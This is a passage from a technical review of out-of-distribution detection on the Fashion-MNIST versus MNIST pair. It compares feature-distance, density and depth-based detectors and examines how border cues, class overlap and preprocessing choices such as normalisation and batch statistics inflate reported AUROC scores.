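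Feature collapse is clearly not complete on this pair. Postels and colleagues write that collapse makes detection from a network's high-level features impossible, which would be true if it were complete. But Ren and colleagues' Mahalanobis score exceeds 0.94 with an ordinary classifier that has no special protection against collapse. DUQ without the penalty also exceeds 0.94, although its separate matrix W_c for each class is meant to limit collapse. Digits probably differ from clothes in some of the same ways that clothes differ from each other, so a clothing classifier has to keep some of the information a detector needs.

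### A depth score on the same features

If ordinary features already separate the datasets well, a better distance measure might improve the result without changing the network. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification*, using *lens depth*, a score for how central a point is within a group of points.

Lens depth is the share of pairs of training images in a class that a new image lies between. The new image counts as lying between two training images if its features are no further from either one's than theirs are from each other. For example, if the training points are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, a new point at 1.5 lies between the points in four of the six pairs, so its depth is 0.67. A new point at 4 has a depth of 0 because it lies between none of them. The detector computes the depth for each clothing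 class and keeps the highest.

The result depends on how distance is defined. With Euclidean distance, a point in the empty space inside a crescent-shaped class would look central. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use the *Fermat distance*, which is the smallest total over all paths that step from one training point to another, where each step adds its length raised to the power 7. A single step of length 1 adds 1, but ten steps of length 0.1 add only 0.000001, so the path with the smallest total follows regions where training points lie close together.

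The standard estimate of this distance starts from the training image nearest to the new image and ignores the gap between them. An image far from all the training images would then get the same depth as the nearest one, when it should get a lower one. Nguyen and colleagues include the gap in the distance, so the depth falls to 0 as an image moves away from the data.

The lens depth experiment used van Amersfoort and colleagues' architecture but cut the features from 256 numbers to 25 to save computing time. Over five training runs, lens depth scored 0.971 ± 0.001, and Euclidean distance to the nearest class centre scored 0.943 ± 0.009. Lens depth about halved the share of garment–digit pairs in the wrong order, from 5.7% to 2.9%. Both scores used the same trained networks, so this comparison is better evidence than one between papers.

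Nguyen and colleagues also point out that Euclidean distance slightly outperformed the Mahalanobis score, and suggest that the features don't follow Gaussian distributions. The figures can't support that suggestion, because the difference is only 0.001 and they took the Mahalanobis figure from Ren and colleagues, who used a different network and reported a standard error of 0.017.

### How much depends on the network?

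The table below lists the main results. "LeNet" is an early small convolutional network, and "three-layer" is the network of van Amersfoort and colleagues.

| Detector | Network | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | LeNet | 0.734 | Ren and colleagues |
| Entropy | LeNet | 0.746 | Ren and colleagues |
| ODIN | LeNet | 0.752 | Ren and colleagues |
| Ensemble of five | LeNet | 0.839 | Ren and colleagues |
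| Extra class for altered clothes | LeNet | 0.877 | Ren and colleagues |
| Equal probabilities on altered clothes | LeNet | 0.904 | Ren and colleagues |
| Mahalanobis distance | LeNet | 0.942 | Ren and colleagues |
| Single softmax network | three-layer | 0.843 | van Amersfoort and colleagues |
| Ensemble of five | three-layer | 0.861 | van Amersfoort and colleagues |
| DUQ without penalty | three-layer | 0.948 | van Amersfoort and colleagues |
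| DUQ, best penalty | three-layer | 0.955 | van Amersfoort and colleagues |
| Euclidean distance | three-layer, 25 features | 0.943 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Lens depth | three-layer, 25 features | 0.971 | Nguyen and colleagues |

Van Amersfoort and colleagues got a score of 0.843 with a single softmax network, while Ren and colleagues got only 0.734 using the top probability and 0.746 using the entropy. The difference of about 0.1 is as large as the gain Ren and colleagues got from training five networks instead of one. Yet the two networks classified clothes about equally well, with accuracies of 92.4% and 92.3%. Classification accuracy therefore doesn't indicate how well a network's probabilities distinguish digits from clothes.

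The architecture may not be the only cause, because the training also differed. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained for 30 passes through the data and Ren and colleagues for 12. Someone who tests a new detector on a better network and compares the result with the 2019 figures could credit the detector with an improvement that came from the network. The safest way to compare detectors is to compute their scores from the same trained networks.

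Ensemble and feature-distance scores seem to depend less on the network. The two ensembles of five differ by only 0.022, and using an ensemble raises the stronger network's score by only 0.018. The Mahalanobis and Euclidean scores are almost equal even though they come from different networks, but two results are too few to establish a pattern.

### Densities fitted to features

Other methods fit a density model to the features instead of the pixels. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2021, fits one Gaussian to the features of each class and treats an image as unfamiliar if its features have low density. Postels and colleagues explain that DDU is meant to prevent feature collapse by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. This takes less computation than DUQ's gradient penalty but requires a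 network with residual layers, which add their input to their output.

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, propose a related method, NUQ, that combines the density of the training features with the labels of the nearest training images. Its uncertainty score is proportional to

√( σ²(x) / (N p(x)) )

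where N is the number of training images, p(x) is the density of their features at x, and σ²(x) measures how mixed the labels near x are. The score is high where training images are sparse, as a detector needs. But if all the nearest neighbours of a digit were trousers, σ² would be zero and, taken literally, the formula would give no uncertainty at all, however far away the neighbours were.

The main image tests of NUQ use larger colour photographs, so they are weak evidence of how it or DDU would rank on Fashion-MNIST versus MNIST. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set and SVHN as the OOD set, NUQ and DDU scored 0.897 and 0.896.

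*Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) reports that a detector built from decision trees rather than a neural network easily separates Fashion-MNIST from QMNIST, the version of MNIST that Yadav and Bottou reconstructed from the original scans. When trained on MNIST instead, the same method could not tell QMNIST from MNIST. This is a useful control because a detector that flagged the reconstructed digits as unfamiliar would be responding to tiny differences in how the files were made.

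### Rejecting digits and doubtful clothes together

The best of these classifier-based scores, 0.971, is below the 0.994 and 0.995 reported for the likelihood ratio and for ROSE with a variational autoencoder. But those detectors require a separate generative model, and they can't show whether a classifier has labelled a garment correctly. A classifier's own uncertainty might help detect both out-of-distribution images and mislabelled garments.

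Van Amersfoort and colleagues mixed the two test sets, counted every prediction on a digit as wrong, and measured accuracy on the images that remained as they rejected more of them. A network that is 92.4% accurate on clothes starts at 46.2%, because half the images are digits. Rejecting exactly the digits would raise its accuracy to 92.4%, and rejecting the misclassified clothes as well would raise it to 100%. DUQ did better than the ensemble of five on this test, even though the ensemble classified clothes more accurately (93.6%). Nguyen and colleagues ran the same test with lens depth, and in all five runs accuracy kept rising as they rejected more images.

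A good detector of unfamiliar images isn't always good at finding a classifier's mistakes. Postels and colleagues measured how well several scores separated correct predictions from wrong ones on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. DDU got an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.782 for the entropy of an ordinary softmax network's predictions.

### An average over ten digits

All the AUROCs above pool the ten digits, which can hide large differences between them. The pooled figure is the average of the AUROCs for the individual digits, weighted by how many test images each digit has. If every digit had the same number of images, a detector could score 0.99 on nine digits and only 0.64 on the tenth and still average 0.955, the same as DUQ. The handwritten 1 is an obvious candidate for the weak digit because it is tall and narrow like a pair of trousers, though its features might still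 lie far from those of any garment. An experimenter could check this without extra training by grouping the existing scores by digit and counting which garments the network predicts for the digits it accepts as in-distribution.

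## Which differences in pixels and classes make the two datasets easy to tell apart?

Fashion-MNIST clothes and MNIST digits are positioned differently in the frame, so a rule that checks only the border of an image should separate most clothes from most digits. Xiao and colleagues trimmed and resized the product photographs in a way that should make a garment touch two opposite sides of the frame. An MNIST digit fits in a 20-pixel box, which leaves about 4 empty pixels on each side.

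The outermost ring of a 28 by 28 image contains 108 pixels. The rule is:

1. Find the brightest of the 108 border pixels.
2. If it is brighter than about 13 out of 255, accept the image as clothing.
3. Otherwise, flag the image as unfamiliar.

The cutoff comes from the 5% tolerance in the trimming step, since 5% of 255 is about 13. Checking for any non-zero border pixel might also work, but partly because it would detect any studio background left at the border. That background has a grey level of 253, not 255, so negating it gives 2.

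Both datasets probably contain exceptions. Shrinking a photograph skips some of its rows and columns, so the tip of a thin strap could disappear from the border. A digit can reach the border because LeCun and colleagues centred digits by their centre of mass. A 7 with a thick bar and a thin stem has a high centre of mass, so centring moves the whole digit down. A digit that fills its box has to shift by about 4 pixels, a fifth of the box's height, to touch the border.

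All this is inferred from how the datasets were made, not measured, but a few lines of code could count the exceptions. If a is the share of clothes that touch the border and b is the share of digits that do, the rule's AUROC is (1 + a − b) / 2. For example, if 97% of clothes and 1% of digits touched the border, the AUROC would be 0.98, slightly above the 0.971 that lens depth reached with a trained classifier.

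### Would a detector trained on clothes use the border?

Writing this rule requires knowing what both datasets look like, so the rule shows at most that a cue exists. A real detector has to find a useful cue from the Fashion-MNIST images alone.

A density model could learn that clothing images rarely have a blank border, but this would barely lower the likelihood it assigns to digits. If none of the 60,000 training images had a blank border, a model that estimated probability from frequency would give one a probability of around 1 in 60,000, which would lower a digit's log-likelihood by about 16 bits. Under the full PixelCNN described earlier, the log-likelihood of digits is about 1,000 bits higher than that of clothes.

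A classifier gains even less from the cue. Clothes of every class touch the border somewhere, so touching it doesn't help to tell the classes apart. The classifier may still learn *which* sides a garment touches, since trousers and sneakers touch different ones. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Beyond the Class Subspace* about any visual property that all the training classes share. They add that regularisation encourages the network to discard such a property, which is a form of the feature collapse described earlier.

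### A linear boundary separates the datasets completely

Just and Ghosal looked for a much more general rule in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*. A linear rule gives each of the 784 pixels a weight h, adds up the weighted pixel values and compares the sum with a threshold β. Two datasets are linearly separable if some choice of weights satisfies

x · h > β for every garment x, and x · h < β for every digit x

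Linear programming can be used to search for such weights, but it takes a lot of memory. Just and Ghosal used a linear support vector machine, which is slower but needs less memory, and found a boundary that separates Fashion-MNIST and MNIST without error. Large positive weights on the border pixels would reproduce much of the frame-edge rule, and the other weights could handle the exceptions.

Such a boundary is very unlikely to exist by chance. For random points in 784 dimensions with random labels, a linear boundary usually exists for up to about 1,570 points and almost never for many more. The two test sets alone contain 20,000 images.

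The colour pair is harder to separate in this way. The best linear boundary misclassified about 18% of CIFAR-10 and 15% of SVHN. A network with only three hidden units did better, with accuracies of 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.1% on SVHN, using just the first 30 of the images' 3,072 principal components. (A principal component is a fixed pattern of pixel weights, and the first few are the patterns along which images vary most.)

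### Do digits "sit inside" the clothing distribution?

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the likelihood reversal to the OOD images sitting inside the training distribution, with about the same mean and less variance. Just and Ghosal object that this explanation relies on the mean and variance of each pixel separately. A small ball in the hole of a ring has the same mean as the ring and less variance in each direction, yet the two shapes don't overlap.

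Linear separability is stronger evidence than this example suggests. A flat boundary can't separate two datasets with the same mean, such as the ball and the ring, because each dataset's mean has to lie on its own side of the boundary. Clothes and digits are linearly separable, so their means must differ, as their average brightness already showed. Linear separability also means that no digit is a weighted average of garments, so digits are outside the clothing data in that geometric sense.

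A density model trained on Fashion-MNIST can still give MNIST images a higher likelihood than Fashion-MNIST images, even though the two are easy to tell apart. The same thing happens with the earlier example of two Gaussians in 784 dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, if the second is moved 10 units along one axis. A threshold at 6.5 on that axis is 6.5 standard deviations from the first mean and 7 from the second, so it would almost certainly separate 10,000 samples of each without error. The move lowers the second set's average log-density under the first Gaussian by 50 nats, but that average is still 244 nats higher than the average for the first Gaussian's own samples.

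Two datasets can be perfectly separable and still show the reversal, even under a perfect model of the training data. The separability leads Just and Ghosal to conclude that the likelihood problem comes from optimisation and high dimensionality. Their result rules out overlap between the images they tested, but it doesn't rule out low variance as a cause.

### Density models that have seen only clothes

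The same paper tests how well simple models can tell digits from clothes without training on digits. It fits the clothing images with a full-covariance Gaussian, which captures how each pixel varies and how every pair of pixels varies together. It also trains a masked autoregressive flow (MAF) in two sizes and a more flexible related model called BNAF. MAF is a normalizing flow that transforms each pixel using the pixels before it. None of these models uses convolutions.

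| Model trained on Fashion-MNIST | Parameters, using all pixels | AUROC, all pixels | AUROC, all components | AUROC, first 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-covariance Gaussian | 0.3 million | 0.865 | – | 0.958 |
| MAF, 5 layers | 1.1 million | 0.918 | 0.843 | 0.978 |
| MAF, 10 layers | 34.6 million | 0.735 | 0.862 | 0.978 |
| BNAF | 44.4 million | 0.500 | 0.830 | 0.991 |

With all pixels, the Gaussian beats two flows that have more than a hundred times as many parameters, because it models how pixels vary together. Suppose two pixels, one on each sleeve of a shirt, both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An image that deviates from the mean by +0.5 at one and −0.5 at the other is close to average at each pixel. But the two pixels rarely move in opposite directions, so the image's squared Mahalanobis distance is 5, compared with an average of 2 for the training images.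 If the model ignored the correlation, the squared distance would be only 0.5, and the image would count as very familiar.

The largest model did no better than chance. BNAF gave the digits a slightly higher average log-likelihood than the clothes (1,943 against 1,906), so the problem isn't limited to the convolutional models that Just and Ghosal blame for it. They calculated the AUROC from a logistic regression on the likelihoods. Because a regression can fit whichever sign works better, the AUROC of 0.5 could hide a slight reversal.

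### What the principal components reveal

The "all components" column uses the same images, described by all 784 principal components instead of 784 pixels. This change only rotates the coordinate system, which preserves distances and densities, so a perfect density model would score the same on both. But BNAF's score rose from 0.500 to 0.830 and the larger MAF's from 0.735 to 0.862, while the smaller MAF's fell from 0.918 to 0.843. Differences this large must come from what the models learn, which supports what Just and Ghosal argue about optimisation.

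BNAF's AUROC improved after the rotation, but the model fit the clothing test images less well, with its average log-likelihood falling from 1,906 to 1,406.

Keeping only the first 100 components helped every model, and the Gaussian's results suggest why. Its log-density is the sum of a contribution from each component. On average, this sum is 325 nats higher for clothes than for digits with all 784 components, and 674 nats higher with only the first 100. If both calculations use the same pixel data, the other 684 components must contribute about 349 nats more for digits than for clothes.

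The first components describe broad patterns, such as the shape of a garment, and the later ones describe fine detail. Clothes have folds, prints and other textures, while most of a digit image is plain black. Digits therefore probably look unusual in their broad layout but very ordinary in their fine detail, so in a model that counts both, the ordinary detail partly cancels out the unusual layout.

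The best number of components isn't obvious in advance. Just and Ghosal kept 100 of 784 for Fashion-MNIST but 2,500 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Their tables don't show how much the results varied over repeated runs.

Under the BNAF model with 100 components, handwritten 1s had a clearly higher median likelihood than the other nine digits, which had similar likelihoods to one another. The paper attributes this to the resemblance between 1s and trousers, and a separate clustering method put one pair of trousers among the 1s. The effect on detection was limited. Even if every wrongly ordered pair of images behind the overall AUROC of 0.991 involved a 1, the AUROC for 1s alone would be about 0.91, since 1s make up roughly a tenth of the digits.

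### New classes and a new kind of picture

The two datasets also differ in their classes, since none of Fashion-MNIST's ten kinds of clothing appears in MNIST. Researchers call a change in which classes appear a *semantic shift*. A change in how images look, with the classes kept the same, is a style shift, often called a "covariate shift". *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines a semantic shift as one where the training and test data share no classes, and a covariate shift as one where the distribution of images, p(x), changes but the probability of each label given the image, p(y | x), does not.

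Both the pixels and the classes change between Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, because the first contains product photographs of clothes and the second contains scanned handwritten digits. The table shows what each combination of these changes could look like for a model trained on clothes.

| | Classes from training | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of picture** | Fashion-MNIST test images | Photographs of a type of clothing left out of training |
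| **Different kind of picture** | Pen drawings of shirts and shoes | MNIST digits |

The standard test compares only Fashion-MNIST's photographs of clothing with MNIST's handwritten digits. A detector that flags only unfamiliar objects and a detector that flags only pen strokes could both get a perfect score. Adding drawings of clothing and photographs of digits would tell them apart, because the first detector should accept a drawing of a shirt and the second should reject it.

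Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, criticise the use of a different dataset as the source of OOD images. Every dataset has quirks from how people collected and prepared it, so better scores may only mean that detectors are getting better at recognising those quirks. They argue that a model in practical use should ignore changes such as camera or compression artefacts and flag only changes that matter to its task. An object classifier should therefore flag a new type of object, but still give a familiar object in an unusual place its usual label.

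### Do detectors respond to style or to content?

No experiment described here separates the shift in pixels from the shift in classes for clothes and digits, but Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky did so for large photographs. Their training set was ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. Their OOD set was 31,807 images from 637 other classes in the larger collection that ImageNet-1K comes from, so both sets were collected the same way. They also removed classes that overlap in meaning, such as "frozen dessert" when "ice cream" is a training class, and classes that people can't reliably tell apart, such as violas and violins.

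In a test of nine detectors on 13 networks, the best detector had an average AUROC of 0.901 against OpenImage-O, an OOD set from another source, compared with 0.846 for the top class probability. Against the matched set, the same detector scored 0.795 and the top class probability scored 0.798, and none of the nine beat the top class probability by more than 0.01.

The detectors did even worse in a direct comparison of the two shifts. This test counted ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of training classes, as familiar and photographs of the 637 new classes as unfamiliar. A detector of new classes should score well above 0.5, but all nine scored between 0.350 and 0.480, with the top class probability scoring highest. They therefore tended to rate known objects in a new style as less familiar than new objects in the usual style.

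They also ran seven detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about the classes. The detectors performed around chance on new classes, as they should, but still scored blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. The same check would take little compute for clothes and digits. If a detector separated them using an untrained network, its success wouldn't depend on the network having learned what clothes look like. The result would be harder to interpret for the Mahalanobis score, because it fits its class averages to training images even when the network is untrained.

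These results come from large colour photographs and may not carry over to small greyscale images, but they make it risky to assume that a detector flags digits because digits aren't clothes. However, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted test images by their degree of semantic shift and style shift, and found that most detectors improve considerably as the semantic shift grows. Some also flag images with a very large style shift. Digits differ greatly from clothing photographs in both semantics and style, so either difference could produce a high score.

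### Clothing classes that look alike

How clearly the clothing classes differ also affects the result, because it determines how uncertain a classifier is about familiar images. T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts have much the same outline. *DCNFIS* (Yeganejou, Honari and colleagues, 2023) points out that only a zipper or a row of buttons, which may be one or two pixels wide, distinguishes a coat from a pullover. T-shirts and dresses are also easy to confuse. The paper's network misclassified a long-sleeved T-shirt in the training set as a pullover and another T-shirt as a dress.

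This overlap hurts any detector that treats uncertainty about the class as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that such a detector measures the model's uncertainty about which known label to assign, not whether the image comes from another source.

Suppose a fifth of the clothing images get top probabilities in the same range as the digits, in random order, while the other four-fifths score above every digit. The overlap then lowers the AUROC to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, no matter how unfamiliar the digits are.

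An experimenter could estimate the effect without retraining by adding together the probabilities of T-shirt, pullover, coat and shirt. An image with 0.50 for coat and 0.45 for pullover would then have 0.95 for "upper-body garment". If the AUROC based on the top probability rises after the classes are merged, confusion between similar clothes was lowering it. The AUROC could also fall, since a digit's probability may be spread over the same four classes.

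### Leaving out some types of clothing

The most direct way to remove the style shift is to train on some clothing classes and test on the others. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that researchers in open-set recognition usually split a single dataset this way, while those in OOD detection add other datasets, although both try to detect new classes.

Yang, Kar and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Fashion-MNIST. They trained a ResNet-50, a much larger network than those in the previous section, on seven clothing classes, using five different splits, and tested it on the three withheld classes and on a pool of other datasets. The last two columns show the same scores after "teacher-guided" training, in which the network must also predict the features that a second network, trained on many kinds of images, produces. Those features exclude the directions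 that separate the clothing classes.

| Score | Withheld clothes | Other datasets | Withheld clothes, teacher-guided | Other datasets, teacher-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 0.738 | 0.934 | 0.784 | 0.845 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.752 | 0.963 | 0.800 | 0.969 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.756 | 0.985 | 0.802 | 0.993 |

With ordinary training, the Mahalanobis score puts only 1.5% of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order when the unfamiliar images come from other datasets, but 24% when they show a new type of clothing. The error rate also rises by about 20 percentage points for the other two detectors, so the increase isn't specific to the Mahalanobis score.

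Teacher-guided training also had opposite effects on the top-probability detector's two scores, raising the one on withheld clothes by 0.046 and lowering the one on other datasets by 0.089. Someone who tested only on other datasets would have concluded that the training made this detector worse. However, the gain on withheld clothes could be chance, because the results vary widely from split to split.

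The scores in the "other datasets" column are for a pool that combines MNIST with SVHN, textures, scenes, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, small ImageNet photographs and chest X-rays. Many of these images are in colour, which makes them easy to tell apart from the greyscale clothes used in training. The score for MNIST alone could be higher or lower.

Clothing classes withheld from training are probably hard to detect because the network's features retain little beyond what separates the seven classes it was trained on. The network represents each image with 2,048 numbers, but after ordinary training, nearly all the variation lies in about six directions, and differences within a class account for only 2.8% of the variance. An unseen sandal will therefore probably have features close to those of sneakers or ankle boots.

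### How hard should a test on withheld classes be?

Even a good detector can score low on withheld clothes when the classes look alike. If the withheld class is "shirt" and the training classes include T-shirts, pullovers and coats, many shirts will look just like training images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a related problem, in which a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat is arguably a new example of a known category. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, warn that some benchmarks are trivial while others contain OOD images that are practically impossible to detect. They found that the choice of OOD data affected the results more than the choice of detector.

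There are 120 ways to withhold three of the ten classes, and withholding the bags is a much easier test than withholding the shirts. This difference probably explains much of the variation between the five splits. For the top class probability, the standard deviation was 0.170 on withheld clothes but only 0.023 on other datasets.

Ahmed and Courville recommend withholding each class in turn and averaging the results, so that the result doesn't depend on a single split. For Fashion-MNIST, that would mean training ten classifiers, which takes little compute if the networks are small. They also propose harder versions with closely related classes. When they withheld one of 12 hound breeds at a time, using the top class probability to detect the withheld breed gave an average precision of 0.24. Average precision is the share of flagged images that are new, averaged over thresholds, and a random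 detector would get about 0.08. They warn that photographs of different classes can still have different backgrounds, so withholding a class reduces the influence of style but doesn't eliminate it.

### Does the cue matter if the detector works?

Someone who runs a clothing classifier might not care why a detector flags a digit. The classifier will mislabel any digit, so rejecting one for its blank border is just as useful as rejecting it for being a digit. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* mentions researchers who want detectors to reject style shifts too, because these often make a model much less accurate. Even Ahmed and Courville accept that tests between datasets may have some value as a very preliminary check of reliability, or for diagnosing faults such as the likelihood problem in density models.

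This is a good defence of using the digits to test whether a system rejects obviously wrong inputs. It is weaker if the user wants to reject inputs that the classifier would get wrong. On that task, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that none of the newer detectors beat the top class probability. A shortcut such as the frame-edge rule can also fail there, because it would accept a handwritten letter that filled the frame and reject an ordinary pullover photographed with a wide margin.

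## How do preprocessing and tuning change the reported score?

The blank border around a digit is a property of the image, but preprocessing can also create differences between the datasets that come only from the experimenter's code. Tuning can give the detector information about the digits, which it is not supposed to have seen.

### Scaling each dataset by its own average

Most image classifiers train on normalised pixels. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1, the network receives (x − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the training pixels. Both datasets have well-known values of m and s, so a programmer can easily normalise each dataset with its own. The table shows what the network receives in that case.

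| | Clothes, clothing constants | Digits, clothing constants | Digits, digit constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black pixel | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.42 |
| White pixel | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.82 |
| Average pixel | 0 | −0.44 | 0 |

When both datasets are normalized with the Fashion-MNIST constants, black pixels have the value −0.81 in both. If MNIST is instead normalized with its own constants, its black pixels become −0.42, and the background alone identifies the source. On the Fashion-MNIST scale, −0.42 corresponds to a dark grey of about 35 out of 255, so every digit appears on a grey background. White ink becomes 2.82, which corresponds to a grey level of 327, above the maximum of 255. A detector that flagged any image with a value above 2.02, the value of white in Fashion-MNIST, would catch every digit with a pixel brighter than about 192, which is nearly all of them, and would never flag a garment.

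Normalizing each dataset with its own constants also removes a real difference between them, because both then have the same average brightness and contrast. The net effect on the score therefore depends on the detector. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used the Fashion-MNIST constants for both datasets and warned that doing otherwise makes the problem "artificially simple", but they didn't measure how much easier it becomes. Nguyen and colleagues also used the same constants for both, so separate normalization doesn't explain their score of 0.971 for lens depth.

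Anyone with a trained classifier could measure the effect of the normalization constants by scoring the MNIST digits twice, once with each dataset's mean and standard deviation. If released code trains on Fashion-MNIST but contains the number 0.1307, which is MNIST's mean pixel value, it may be normalizing with the wrong dataset's constants.

### Batches made up only of digits

Batch normalisation, a common layer in image networks, repeats this calculation inside the network. For each channel of activations z, it computes

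BN(z) = γ (z − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

The network learns γ and β, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images. At test time, the layer should switch to evaluation mode and use averages stored from the training set. If the experimenter forgets the switch and loads the two test sets separately, the layer normalises the digits using other digits, and each image's score depends on the rest of its batch.

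*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* measured the effect of switching from stored to batch statistics in RealNVP, a normalizing flow. With a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, the switch moved the Fashion-MNIST test images only from 2.92 to 2.94 bits per dimension. It moved the MNIST digits from 1.74 to 9.47, an increase of about 6,060 bits per image. The digits' new score is worse than the 8 bits per dimension from assigning equal probability to every pixel value. On the colour pair, the same switch moved CIFAR-10 from 3.48 to 3.51 and SVHN from 2.44 to 11.10.

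The paper shows how this can happen with a small flow that normalises one variable and adds the result to a second. In training, the first variable is always close to −1 or 1, so its standard deviation is 1. The OOD values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Normalising them with the stored training statistics leaves them unchanged, but normalising them with their own batch's statistics multiplies them by about 3.5. This pushes the second variable away from the centre of the flow's Gaussian, and the average log-likelihood of the OOD data falls from −1.92 to −2.38. The same formula gives the training data an average of −2.84 with either set of statistics, which is lower than both OOD averages, so the example explains the fall but not the change in ranking.

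It is less certain whether batch statistics raise or lower the score for a classifier. They make each channel's average match the average for clothes, which could make some features of the digits look more ordinary. Van Amersfoort and colleagues list using batch statistics as the other step that makes the problem too easy, again without a measurement.

A real system can't rely on batch statistics, because unfamiliar inputs rarely arrive in whole batches. A single image with very different activations can also make its entire batch look unusual, including any garments in it.

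*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* deliberately uses the effect of batch composition on likelihood. Its detector places a test image in batches where 10% and then 90% of the images come from the test source and the rest from the training set, and measures how much the image's likelihood changes. This gives an AUROC of 1.00 on MNIST, compared with 0.10 for plain likelihood. But the other test images in each batch are also digits, so the detector has evidence about a whole group. Its 1.00 therefore isn't directly comparable to the 0.994 of the likelihood ratio, which scores each image alone.

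### Raw, rescaled and binarised pixels

Ren and colleagues obtained the likelihood ratio's AUROC of 0.994 with a PixelCNN++ that took raw pixel values from 0 to 255. When they rescaled the inputs to between −1 and 1, the AUROC fell to 0.936 and the FPR80 rose from 0.001 to 0.025. They suggest that unscaled inputs change the network's starting point in a way that produces a better background model. However, they also trained the rescaled version for 600,000 steps instead of 50,000, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from rescaling.

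The 0.058 drop in score is still far larger than the gaps between the best published scores on this pair. Ren and colleagues used the unscaled version for the greyscale pair and the rescaled version for the colour pair, where it gave more stable results. The results they report for the greyscale choice are on MNIST, which is the test data. If they based the choice on those results, the test data influenced this setting, even though they used NotMNIST to choose the others.

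The effect of rescaling pixel values on the reported likelihoods depends on the model. A PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to the same 256 grey values whatever the scale of its inputs, so its bits per dimension remain comparable. A flow computes a density, and dividing every pixel by 256 multiplies that density by 256 per pixel. This lowers the reported score by 8 bits per dimension, so 3 in one paper and −5 in another can describe the same model. The AUROC doesn't change because the shift is the same for every image.

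Leaving only the OOD set unscaled is a much bigger change. If a network trained on values from 0 to 1 receives digits with values up to 255, a distance-based detector should find them very easily. A detector that uses the top class probability may miss them, because larger features tend to push that probability towards 1. Charpentier and colleagues, who developed Posterior Networks, deliberately test on unscaled inputs. This is a reasonable test of behaviour far outside the training range, but it gives little evidence of how well a detector recognises digits.

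Some experiments binarise the images, turning every pixel black or white. Encoding a pixel with a uniform guess then takes 1 bit instead of 8, so the likelihoods aren't comparable with those for 256 grey levels. The method of binarising also matters. A fixed threshold removes most of the shading and fabric texture that make clothes take many bits to encode, but it changes the digits little because they were originally black and white. This should narrow the likelihood gap between the datasets.

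Another method makes each pixel white with a probability equal to its brightness. A mid-grey pixel is then equally likely to be black or white, so any model needs at least one bit on average to encode it. A garment with 300 such pixels needs at least 300 bits on average. Digits have few mid-grey pixels, so they should keep much of their likelihood advantage.

Reversing black and white can change the score even more. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* reports a plain-likelihood AUROC of 0.00 on Omniglot characters for a variational autoencoder trained on Fashion-MNIST, while Choi and colleagues got 1.000 with the same kind of model. A likely explanation is that Omniglot's original files show dark strokes on white, and only some programs invert them to match the other datasets.

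### Noise, padding and resizing

Flows need a little noise in their training images, usually a random amount of up to one grey level added to each pixel. Grey levels are whole numbers, so without noise a flow can raise its likelihood indefinitely by putting an ever narrower spike of density on each one. This would probably raise the likelihood of digits more than that of clothes, because black is the most common value and digits have more black pixels.

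Stronger noise changes how the digits score relative to the clothes. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 grey levels takes about 3.4 bits per pixel to encode under any model, unless the program cuts off values below black. That is more than Glow's average for clothes without the noise. Adding the noise to both datasets makes black background take nearly as many bits as fabric, which shrinks the digits' lead in likelihood. If only the digits receive it, they become easy to detect, as Kim and Yoon's experiments on colour images illustrate.

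Many networks take images of 32 by 32 pixels. Padding a 28 by 28 image with black adds 240 pixels that a model can encode in very few bits, so the total number of bits hardly changes, but the experimenter now divides it by 1,024 instead of 784. Glow's averages of 2.958 bits per pixel for clothes and 1.833 for digits would fall to about 2.26 and 1.40 without any improvement in the model. The AUROC should stay almost the same, because every image gets the same border.

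Enlarging the image by interpolation makes each new pixel a mixture of its neighbours, so pixels become easier to predict from those around them and the hard edges of the digits gain intermediate greys. Unlike padding, interpolation can change the scores of different images by different amounts, so it can change how the images rank. It can also change the size of the compressed file, and therefore the complexity score.

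Preprocessing and tuning choices make a table of scores hard to interpret when some are copied from other papers. Nguyen and colleagues list scores for six methods on this dataset pair but ran only two of them, lens depth and Euclidean distance. The other four scores come from two earlier papers, and one of the four is for the likelihood ratio with unscaled pixels.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, avoided this problem for Fashion-MNIST against KMNIST by computing four uncertainty scores from the same Bayesian networks. The AUROCs were between 0.665 and 0.735. Anything unusual in their preprocessing would affect all four scores, though not necessarily equally. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes detector rankings as unstable across training pipelines, datasets and architectures.

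### Choosing settings without seeing the digits

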